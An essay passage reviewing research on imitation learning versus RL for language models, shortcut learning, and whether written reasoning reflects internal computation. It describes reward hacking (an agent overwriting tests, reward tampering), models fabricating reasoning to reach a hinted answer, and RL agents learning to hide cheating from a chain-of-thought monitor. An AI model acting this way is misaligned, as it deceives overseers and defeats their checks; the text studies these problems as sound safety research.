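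Sutton describes the imitation objective correctly, since J(θ) contains no reward. But the shopping results favour Patel on the narrower question of where RL should start, because Yao and colleagues' agent did worse than a fixed rule when it learned by RL without imitating people first.

A reward also doesn't remove every shortcut. If the right product always ranks first during training, clicking the first result earns the full reward, so RL doesn't train an agent to read the descriptions any more than cloning does. The reward helps only if the shortcut sometimes fails. Sutton has in mind agents that keep learning while in use, and such an agent would lose reward as soon as someone shuffled the results. The experiments below all stop training before the test, so they don't evaluate that part of his argument.

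### Changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each. During RL, a program checked each answer and returned a reward and a message, after which the model could revise its answer.

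One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. For example, a jack, a king and two 2s make 24 with the training values as 10 + 10 + 2 + 2, but the test values require a different formula, such as 11 + 13 + 2 − 2. In the other task, the model followed written directions through real streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones, such as "slightly right".

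Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones. They also trained it on routes in New York and tested it on an existing benchmark of routes in other cities. All figures in the table are percentages. Those for changed directions are the share of correct steps, and those for cards are the share of games solved.

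| Change in the test | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, surroundings as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, surroundings as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered every score, while RL raised every score. A loss of navigation skill alone can't explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, because guessing at random among the few permitted moves would get more than 1.3% of steps right. The model had probably stopped giving permitted moves at all. RL helped much less in the card game, where the model still failed about 85% of games with the new values and so was far from mastering the general form of the game.

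The starting model matters as much as the comparison. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling replies that the checking program could not score. RL also couldn't restore performance under new rules when it started from a model with too much SFT. The experiment therefore compares more imitation with RL that follows a moderate amount of imitation, which is close to the arrangement Patel defended. (Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek did without SFT, using a different base model.)

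The chance to revise answers also contributed to RL's advantage. In the text version of the card game, RL with up to ten attempts per problem raised the score under new rules by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points with one attempt. Much of what the model learned from RL may have been how to use the checker's messages.

### Instructions that never change

In this training data, the sentence that gives the card values is the same in every example. It doesn't help predict the answer, so SFT doesn't train the model to use it. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) proposed that this explains most of the failure, and designed a test that could have disproved it.

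The experiments used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. A search program demonstrated 3,981 moves on a six-by-six grid with one box. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B learned from these demonstrations, in which the commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt renamed the commands, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4, both models' success rates fell to zero.

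Lin and colleagues then built a "fake environment", in which the prompt asks for the new commands but the game accepts only the old ones. A model that had lost the ability to solve the puzzles would fail here too, but Qwen solved 93% and Llama 90%, close to their scores on ordinary puzzles (98% and 92%). Both models had kept the skill and were ignoring the instruction. Llama also ignored the instruction in the card game, but Qwen didn't. Qwen solved about a quarter of the card games with new values of 5 or 7 and almost none in the fake version, so unvarying instructions don't explain every case.

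To make the instruction matter, the researchers replaced the four command names with randomly chosen words in each training example and stated in the prompt which direction each word meant. They also tried training on written reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on the same task by RL, keeping only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. The table gives the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

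| Training | Familiar puzzles | Numbers as commands | Random symbols as commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| Moves, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| Reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT on reasoning | 90 | 69 | 55 | 10 | 0 |

Varied commands almost eliminated the dependence on old names, even though the model learned by behaviour cloning from a search program. Gu and colleagues' renaming experiments did not include a model trained this way. The result is strong evidence that imitation doesn't have to produce this shortcut.

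But varied commands did not teach the model to solve harder puzzles, and without reasoning they slightly reduced its success on them. Results in the card game were similar. With varied card values in training, Qwen's success rate rose from 25% to 70% when the face cards counted as 7. When they counted as 12, a number it had not practised with, the success rate rose only from 7% to 9%. Training on reasoning raised the success rate with 12 to 85%, or to 90% when combined with varied values.

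Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with the right data can match or beat RL. The table supports this for their RL models, but those are weak baselines. In Sokoban, the reward was for choosing the same move as the search program, so RL also trained the model to match a demonstrator and didn't directly reward solving the puzzle. Llama solved only 43% of familiar puzzles after RL, which suggests its training went badly. For each method, the researchers also reported the saved model with the best average across the test conditions, so they chose which models to report partly using the test results. On card games with five cards, Llama still did better with RL (37%) than with varied reasoning traces (23%).

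### Equal amounts of data

SFT also tends to use less data than RL in these comparisons. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that a model typically makes several attempts at each problem during RL, eight in their experiments, but is shown a single correct solution during SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on 12 other tasks in areas such as science and planning.

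RL raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. On those tasks, training on solutions from the RL-trained model worked better than training on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, perhaps because the former were closer to what the student model would already write. A mixture with 30% from the stronger model worked better than either source alone.

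The researchers then used SFT on more solutions to the same problems. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced during training, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, to match the total number of attempts in RL, SFT did about as well as RL, and it did better with a mixture of 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger one. So the best imitators learned from data in which roughly 70% of the answers were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain useful steps, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that training on solutions with wrong final answers gave most of the benefit of training on correct ones.

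Some individual scores suggest that the averages don't measure reasoning alone. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2, the RL-trained model 45.7, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1. Guessing would give about 10, so the last model probably didn't give its answers in the required format. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, the two trained models scored nearly the same (42.9 and 42.1). Part of RL's apparent advantage may therefore come from changing the model's other behavior less.

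Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to the methods it contains. They had another model label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, most of them rare. In larger datasets, more of the rare methods appeared at least 100 times. Models trained on these datasets also used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them. This is only a correlation, because larger datasets differ in other ways too. A more direct test would be to remove the rare methods from a large dataset while keeping its size the same.

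They also prove a result about a much simpler learner, a single attention layer that takes one training step. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own method and its own cue in the question.
- In the demonstrations, one method is common and the rest are rare.
- Pretraining has already linked each cue to its answer, so training only has to teach the model which cues to attend to.
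- RL maximises the exact expected reward, so it gets credit for every correct method without having to find it by trial.

In the test, each question contains only one of its cues, so only the matching method works. If every method needed in the test makes up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations for its question, SFT's error is at most proportional to 1/K³. If every needed method makes up at most 1/K of them, SFT is right at most half the time. RL's error is at most proportional to 1/K³ in both cases.

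With K = 1,000, these thresholds would be about 14% and 0.1%, though the numbers are only an illustration because the theorem describes what happens as K grows. The theorem doesn't cover the range between the thresholds. At most six methods can reach the higher threshold on any one question, so the guarantee for SFT covers few methods per question. The theorem also concerns a method's share of the data, and collecting more solutions from the same source makes a rare method appear more often without raising its share on average. The proof therefore supports the general idea that coverage matters, but it doesn't account for the gains in the experiments.

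In both replies to Chu and colleagues, the best data for imitation came mostly or entirely from models that had already gone through RL. The replies show that SFT can pass on abilities that RL helped produce, and that SFT's poor results in earlier comparisons were due in large part to narrow data. They don't show that training only on recorded human demonstrations would give the same result.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

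Training on a large, varied set of demonstrations can also fail if the student model lacks the knowledge behind them. In 2023, many developers hoped to bring small open models up to the level of ChatGPT by training them on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online or earlier researchers had collected.

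Crowd workers who didn't know which model wrote which answer rated about 70% of the imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, general academic questions and programming, the imitators did no better than the same models before imitation training, and sometimes did worse. Training on more conversations did not help. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explain how one RL algorithm improves on another. Both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct while the imitator's is completely wrong.

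Imitation worked much better when Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on a narrow task, using ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 synthetic questions about facts in Wikipedia. The model's accuracy on real questions of that kind rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger base model also helped more than adding conversations. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the models imitating it, and that a comparatively small set of conversations couldn't make up the difference.

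In this study, broad imitation failed with weak models, and the study did not compare it with RL. Base models have improved greatly since then, and later successes such as *s1* relied on a base model that already knew much of the mathematics. The way the raters were fooled still matters, because an imitator learns the form of a good answer more easily than the knowledge needed to write one.

### Supervising steps or outcomes

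Imitating human solutions can also produce sounder reasoning than rewarding correct answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using the school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues had collected. One model learned by SFT on the human-written steps. Another started with five worked examples in its prompt and then learned by a simple form of RL, in which it generated many solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer.

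At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave its most common answer. The models were about equally accurate, with final-answer error rates of 22.3% for SFT and 23.5% for RL. People checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each model and found at least one mistake in 11.4% of SFT's solutions and 19.8% of RL's. The RL model therefore reached a right answer through faulty steps on about 15% of all problems, compared with about 9% for the SFT model. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. Counting only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, the rates were 4.8% for SFT and 7.9% for RL. Counting those in which at least one rater did, they were 18.0% and 31.7%.

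One of the faulty solutions answers a problem about how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2. The answer, 12, is right, so a reward for correct answers would reinforce the whole solution, including the nonsensical statement about days.

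Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to judge solutions, one only on whether the final answer was right and the other on people's judgements of the steps. The first model's judgements matched the correctness of the steps (85%) more often than the correctness of the final answers (77%), even though it was trained on the answers. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer. When a reward model also chose the final solution, the rate of faulty steps was 5.5% after RL with the first model and 12.4% after RL that rewarded the answer directly. A model can therefore learn something about the steps from outcome labels, but the researchers warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

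Neither kind of supervision clearly helped with unfamiliar problems. On algebra questions from another dataset, all the models got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no noticeable pattern by type of training.

The study also does not cleanly separate imitation from RL, because its RL consisted of supervised training on the model's own successful solutions, with the same loss as SFT. The two methods differed in who wrote the solutions and how the trainer selected them. If faulty steps are more common in the model's successful solutions, even plain behaviour cloning will teach those steps.

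### Letting an expert finish the agent's attempts

Another way to improve demonstrations is to collect them where the student goes wrong, as DAgger does. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to agents that repair software in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, using language models as both students and experts. The work came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

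The student starts repairing a bug alone. At a random turn, no later than the 30th, the expert takes over and finishes the repair. The expert receives the full history in its own format, with no hint that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and the expert then located it, wrote a repair and tested it. The researchers discard runs in which the final program fails its tests. They train the student only on the expert's turns, so the student sees its mistakes as context but isn't trained to repeat them. Wang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues treated errors in their traces the same way, but here the student made the errors itself.

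In DAgger, the expert supplies a single action at each of the student's steps. Letting the expert finish the run instead allows the whole run to be tested. It also takes less compute, because the models don't have to process a fresh history at every step. However, the method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the expert's actions create the situations in the later part of each run.

In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer's team measured the drift that makes such corrections useful. They converted the histories of many runs into vectors and compared the student's with the expert's at each turn. The vectors grew further apart as runs went on, even for students trained to imitate the expert, while those from separate runs by the expert stayed close to each other. The drift was about the same for students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.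 This is direct evidence that language-model agents drift away from their demonstrations during a run, as the theory predicts, although the measure also counts harmless differences in approach.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, expert corrections improved on ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger. Lauffer and colleagues' best 32-billion-parameter model repaired 40.0% of the bugs. In their tests, a published model of the same size, trained on a similar number of complete expert runs, repaired 36.4%, but its developers had reported 40.2%. Tests run by one team under the same conditions make a fairer comparison, but the gap between the published model's two scores is as large as the claimed improvement. Lauffer and colleagues reported that mixing corrections with complete expert runs gave the best results.

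Some of the student's own runs passed all the tests but contained long loops in which the student kept reading files piece by piece. These nearly identical actions make up much of the trace, so they have a large effect on training, and the team found that such runs could make a model much worse. Passing the tests therefore didn't guarantee that a run was suitable for training. For its main comparison, the team removed runs with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. The loops resemble the copycat problem in robots, though here the repetition was already in the training data. Even with these runs removed, training on the student's own complete, successful runs made the larger model worse, so obvious loops can't be the whole problem.

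### Giving shortcut examples less weight

A trainer could also keep the existing demonstrations and try to detect which ones teach a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing each example's gradient, the change it would make to the model's weights, with the average gradient on a separate validation set, in which the shortcut doesn't work.

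A, the alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is near 1 if learning from the example would also help on the validation set, and zero or negative if it wouldn't. R is the share of the example's gradient that comes from the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning before it. With the settings in their experiments, the shortcut score S and the example's weight w in training are

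S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

w = exp(−3S)

An example with A = 0.5 and R = 0.4 has a score of zero and keeps its full weight of 1. An example with A = 0.1 and R = 0.8 has a score of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its weight falls to about 0.22.

For suspicious examples, the method also reduces the part of the gradient that comes from the answer and, if A is below 0.3, removes the part that lies along the validation gradient. That second part is harmful when A is negative, but when A is between 0 and 0.3 it would have helped on the validation set, so removing it seems to work against the method's purpose.

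Cao and colleagues report that their method significantly improved robustness in tests of a transformer with only 3.2 million parameters on three artificial tasks. In one task, the model has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. The training data followed the shortcut rule in 70% of examples and the true rule in 30%. Across the three tasks, ordinary SFT reached an average accuracy of 68.8% and a robustness score of 19.4. Filtering the data raised accuracy to 74.7% and the robustness score to 54.6.

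If the shortcut rule also determined the answers in that 70%, some of them were wrong, since 6 + 1 would count as at least 10. Detecting wrong answers is different from detecting correct demonstrations that happen to fit a shortcut, and probably easier. The method also needs a validation set that follows the true rule, which here had 500 examples, compared with 2,000 in the training set. A trainer who can build such a set already knows where the shortcut and the intended procedure give different answers, and could add similar examples to the training data, as Lin and colleagues did with command names.

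### Exploiting the reward

RL can also teach a model shortcuts that earn the reward without doing what the trainer wanted. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward whenever a program passes its tests. If honest repairs pass 40% of the time and overwriting the tests always works, RL will favour overwriting once the agent has tried it. A model that imitates careful programmers sees no examples of overwriting to copy. But an imitator could still learn to overwrite tests if its demonstrations came from another model that did so, and a filter that keeps only successful runs would keep those demonstrations.

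In milder cases, the reward is merely incomplete. Yao and colleagues' shopping agent earned partial credit for products in the wrong size, and after RL its average score rose even though it chose options less accurately. A better score under RL therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the intended procedure, even when the interface stays the same.

Uesato and colleagues discuss a more serious case, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward. Their hypothetical example is an assistant trained to maximise its users' reported satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Judging each action on its merits, before seeing its results, would remove this incentive, because a later change in what users want would not raise the reward for the action that caused it. But the judges have to understand the task well enough to recognise a good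 action. Penalising tampering when someone notices it is less demanding, but doesn't address tampering that goes undetected.

The opportunity for exploitation depends on the task. Chu and colleagues changed the rules between training and testing but scored both automatically, so a trick that exploited a flaw in the scoring program could have carried over. This is unlikely in the card game, because a program can fully check whether a formula uses the four cards and equals 24. A program can't check as fully whether a purchase was what the customer wanted.

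## Evidence from inside models: the procedure shown and the procedure computed

If nobody can fully check whether a result is what the customer wanted, a trainer might check the steps that led to it. Demonstrations seem to help with this, because a model that works the way people do leaves a record people can follow.

### The argument for checking steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this case in a 2022 essay for Ought, which was then building the AI research assistant Elicit. They distinguish two reasons to trust a system: its results have scored well in the past, or someone understands what each part does and how the parts fit together. The second reason is why engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work.

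Ought's main example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer searches for studies, checks each one for relevance, design and bias, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. People can demonstrate each subtask, so a model can learn each one separately. Ought expects the method to work where results arrive too late to train on, as with forecasts decades ahead, and to avoid rewarding a system for gaming a measure of success.

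The argument depends on four premises:

- The task divides into short steps that make sense on their own.
- People can demonstrate the steps, or can tell when one is wrong.
- Training keeps each step to its own role and doesn't adjust it to raise the final score.
- The visible steps are the ones that determine the answer.

The essay concedes that the third premise will come under pressure, because training a whole system on its final score can almost always improve that score. Such training makes the parts lose their separate meanings. A reader who replied to Ought on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, doubted that the people who maintain real systems would resist training them this way.

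The fourth premise matters most for traces, because it can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a shopping agent always picks the first result, then writes that it compared all ten products and that the first one fits best. Whenever the first one does fit, a person checking the steps will approve them. Ought acknowledges the underlying difficulty that training adjusts every layer of a neural network to make the whole network perform well, and therefore recommends limiting hidden computation. Researchers have to look at that computation to find out whether the visible steps determine the answer.

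### How researchers trace a computation

As a network processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can read and change. If changing a particular group of these numbers changes the answer in a predictable way, that group probably helped produce the answer.

The numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, addressed this by training a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The substitute approximates the original with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features strengthened which others. The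 graph describes the substitute, so they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by suppressing or adding features there.

For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it uses the intermediate step. But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The two-step procedure and a shortcut operate side by side, so training may teach a model both.

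### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit using what is in effect a memorised addition table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

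Experiments on the original model support the division into two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the account is incomplete.

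The model evidently also uses this method, which differs from the arithmetic teachers teach, outside explicit addition problems. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal was founded ended in 9, so the year of volume 36 should end in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

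The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but it doesn't match the paths in the graph. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each ability. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and to add through whatever internal changes made its answers right. The imitation objective J(θ) allows this mismatch. A line such as "36 + 59 = 95" trains the model to give 95 a high probability, however it computes the answer, and a passage about carrying trains it to write such passages. Nothing in the objective compares the model's explanation with its computation. More examples of people explaining their arithmetic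 could therefore make the model's explanations more convincing without changing how it adds.

In this example, the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. If the model had first written out the digits and the carried 1, those steps would have been part of its input when it wrote 95, and it might have used them. The example is therefore good evidence against trusting a model's later account of its own method, but weaker evidence about steps written before an answer.

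### Many heuristics, or one exact method

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in four openly available models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They used a technique called activation patching. To study "226 − 68 =", they ran a model on an unrelated sum such as "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. Then they ran the subtraction and replaced the activations of one component at a time with the saved ones. If the component mattered, the probability of the right answer, 158, fell and the probability of 38, the answer to the unrelated sum, rose.

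In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the prompt, where the later layers work out the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. It takes many of these neurons together to identify a specific answer such as 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor simply memorise sums.

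The researchers assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one simple pattern. The labels are approximate, because an overlap of just over 60% between a neuron's activity and a pattern was enough to count as a match.

To measure how much of the models' behaviour the components they had found could explain, they replaced the activations of everything else with averages and calculated

F = (S_circuit − S_none) / (S_full − S_none)

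Each S is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer. "Full" refers to the intact model, "circuit" to the set of components under study, and "none" to the model with averages in place of every component. S_full is 1 when the model answers correctly, so if S_none were 0.5 and S_circuit 0.98, F would be 0.48 / 0.5, or 0.96. The actual average across the four operations was also 0.96, but the researchers used only problems that the model had answered correctly, so the figure doesn't cover its mistakes.

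Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock face, provides a contrast. Lindsey and colleagues summarise earlier research in which single-layer transformers learned this task by representing numbers as points on a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed that these networks use an algorithm later called the "Clock". On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. To find the time five hours after 9 o'clock, the algorithm adds 150 degrees to 270. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

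Adding turns gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, and the networks learned to do it without anyone demonstrating the method. Another team proposed that some architectures learn a different method, the "Pizza" algorithm. The contrast with large models is only partial, because a more recent study by Kantamneni and Tegmark identified a version of the turn-adding method, called the Clock algorithm, as one of the mechanisms that language models use for ordinary addition.

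An unfamiliar procedure can therefore still be reliable. The Clock algorithm looks nothing like school arithmetic but is exact, and so is finding parity by counting all the 1s at once. A bag of heuristics looks just as strange, but its reliability depends on how well its patterns cover the numbers it is given. Familiar procedures can also produce errors, as when someone forgets to carry a 1.

An unfamiliar procedure does lose the benefit that Ought had in mind, because a person can't check its steps against their own. They have to test its results widely or analyse it mathematically, and the analysis is much harder for thousands of overlapping heuristics than for rotations around a circle.

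### Working that precedes the answer

The steps a model writes before its answer, often called its chain of thought, can affect that answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was calculating the root, and the graph contained a matching calculation from the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

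The third example used the same cosine, but the user also wrote in the prompt that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer.

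The steps in the third example lead to the answer, since 0.8 × 5 is 4. A supervisor who checked only that each line followed from the one before would find no fault with the multiplication. They would have to calculate the cosine themselves (it is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians) to discover that the model had made up its value.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four criteria for judging whether written steps faithfully explain an answer. It illustrates some of them with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The written steps find the third side, 13, and add the three sides to get a perimeter of 30.

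- *Causal relevance.* Each step affects the conclusion. If someone replaces a step with its opposite and the model still answers 30, the step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion comes from the written reasoning. This fails if the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32 and the model copies 32 without mentioning the hint.
- *Completeness.* The steps include every factor that was critical to the answer.
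- *Soundness.* The steps follow the rules of good reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, because a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately.

An explanation can be incomplete and still affect the answer. Suppose the model works out the third side in writing but also recognises a triangle it has often met in training. The written calculation contributes to the answer, though the explanation omits the recognition. This makes it harder to interpret a test that deletes a step to see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using the step, or it may have fallen back on recognising the triangle. If the answer changes, the edit may have disrupted the model only because the resulting text was unlike anything it would write.

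Barez and colleagues place the 36 + 59 example in this category and describe such explanations as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous here, because besides leaving out the estimate and the table of last digits, the model described a carrying step that the analysis did not find.

Rhyming verse is a better example of an omission, because a model can plan a rhyme without the plan appearing in the text. After writing a line that ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line, and the choice of rhyme shaped the words leading up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted a different planned word at that point in 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. The model planned at least one line ahead, which bears on Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture that next-token training on novels wouldn't teach a model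 to plan. But commercial models receive other training too, so the planning may not come from next-token training, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

### How often models leave out what influenced them

Experiments that add hints to the prompt provide some numbers, but they don't trace the computation. In one that Barez and colleagues review, researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then often chose that position on new questions, a shortcut similar to clicking the first result. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning justified the choice without ever mentioning the position, so a person who read only that reasoning would not have found the shortcut.

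In another experiment, the prompt included an explicit answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it in about 25% of cases and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. A different study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained specifically to reason. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's two results shows how much the rate depends on the test. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

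Many researchers nevertheless rely on the assumption that a model's written reasoning reflects its computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and about 22% of the papers had methods or safety arguments that would fail if this assumption were false. Among 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

### Tasks that require written steps

Defenders of chain of thought reply that the worst examples come from easy problems. A model can add two small numbers internally, so it doesn't need its written steps. On a hard enough problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and recommend judging faithfulness task by task.

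The word-problem results from Puduppully and colleagues fit the reply well, since correct traces helped small models far more on long problems than on short ones. But even if a model needs to write something, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they previously failed, and swapped traces had a similar effect in the maze experiments.

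Reading a model's reasoning can still catch harmful plans if they are complicated enough that the model needs to write them down. In research that Barez and colleagues describe, the written reasoning of RL agents revealed that they were exploiting flaws in their rewards. When the researchers made a monitor's verdict on that reasoning part of the reward, the agents learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to cheat. Rewarding steps that look right can therefore also favour steps that hide what the model is doing.

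### Making the answer depend on the steps

Another approach is to build a system in which the answer has to depend on the visible steps. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, divided the work among several language models, each fine-tuned on its own part of recorded reasoning traces. One model uses the question to select relevant statements from a supplied text. It can output only the statements' labels, so it can't introduce a made-up fact. A second model draws a conclusion from the selected statements without access to the question, which prevents it from guessing the answer and working backwards. A third determines when the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question.

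For example, the system might have to choose the best way to reduce air traffic congestion at an airport. The first model selects the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The second infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. The next step combines this with the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and the system chooses the option of adding runways.

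The system answered 88.1% of questions correctly on a set of logic problems and 78.1% on school science questions, well above the scores of models trained to write a proof and then an answer. Creswell and Shanahan never trained the system as a whole on its final answers, so it also satisfies the third premise of Ought's argument. Hiding the question works much like hiding the irrelevant parts of a program's trace.

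This design guarantees that information flows through the text, but not that every conclusion follows from the selected statements. The selecting model also receives the question, so it could predict an answer and pick statements that favour it. The method also needs recorded steps to train on and a text that contains the relevant facts, and a shopper's clicks don't supply the statements or the conclusions.

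### The reach of internal evidence

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. For example, they leave out why the model attends to some earlier words and not others, so the analysis of the cosine problem can't explain why the model used the hint. The researchers caution that if a search like this found nothing wrong, it would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

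Most of these analyses also can't isolate the effect of demonstrations. Claude 3.5 Haiku went through several kinds of training. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied learned arithmetic from general text, with no special training on worked sums, and the same heuristics already accounted for most of their accuracy early in training.

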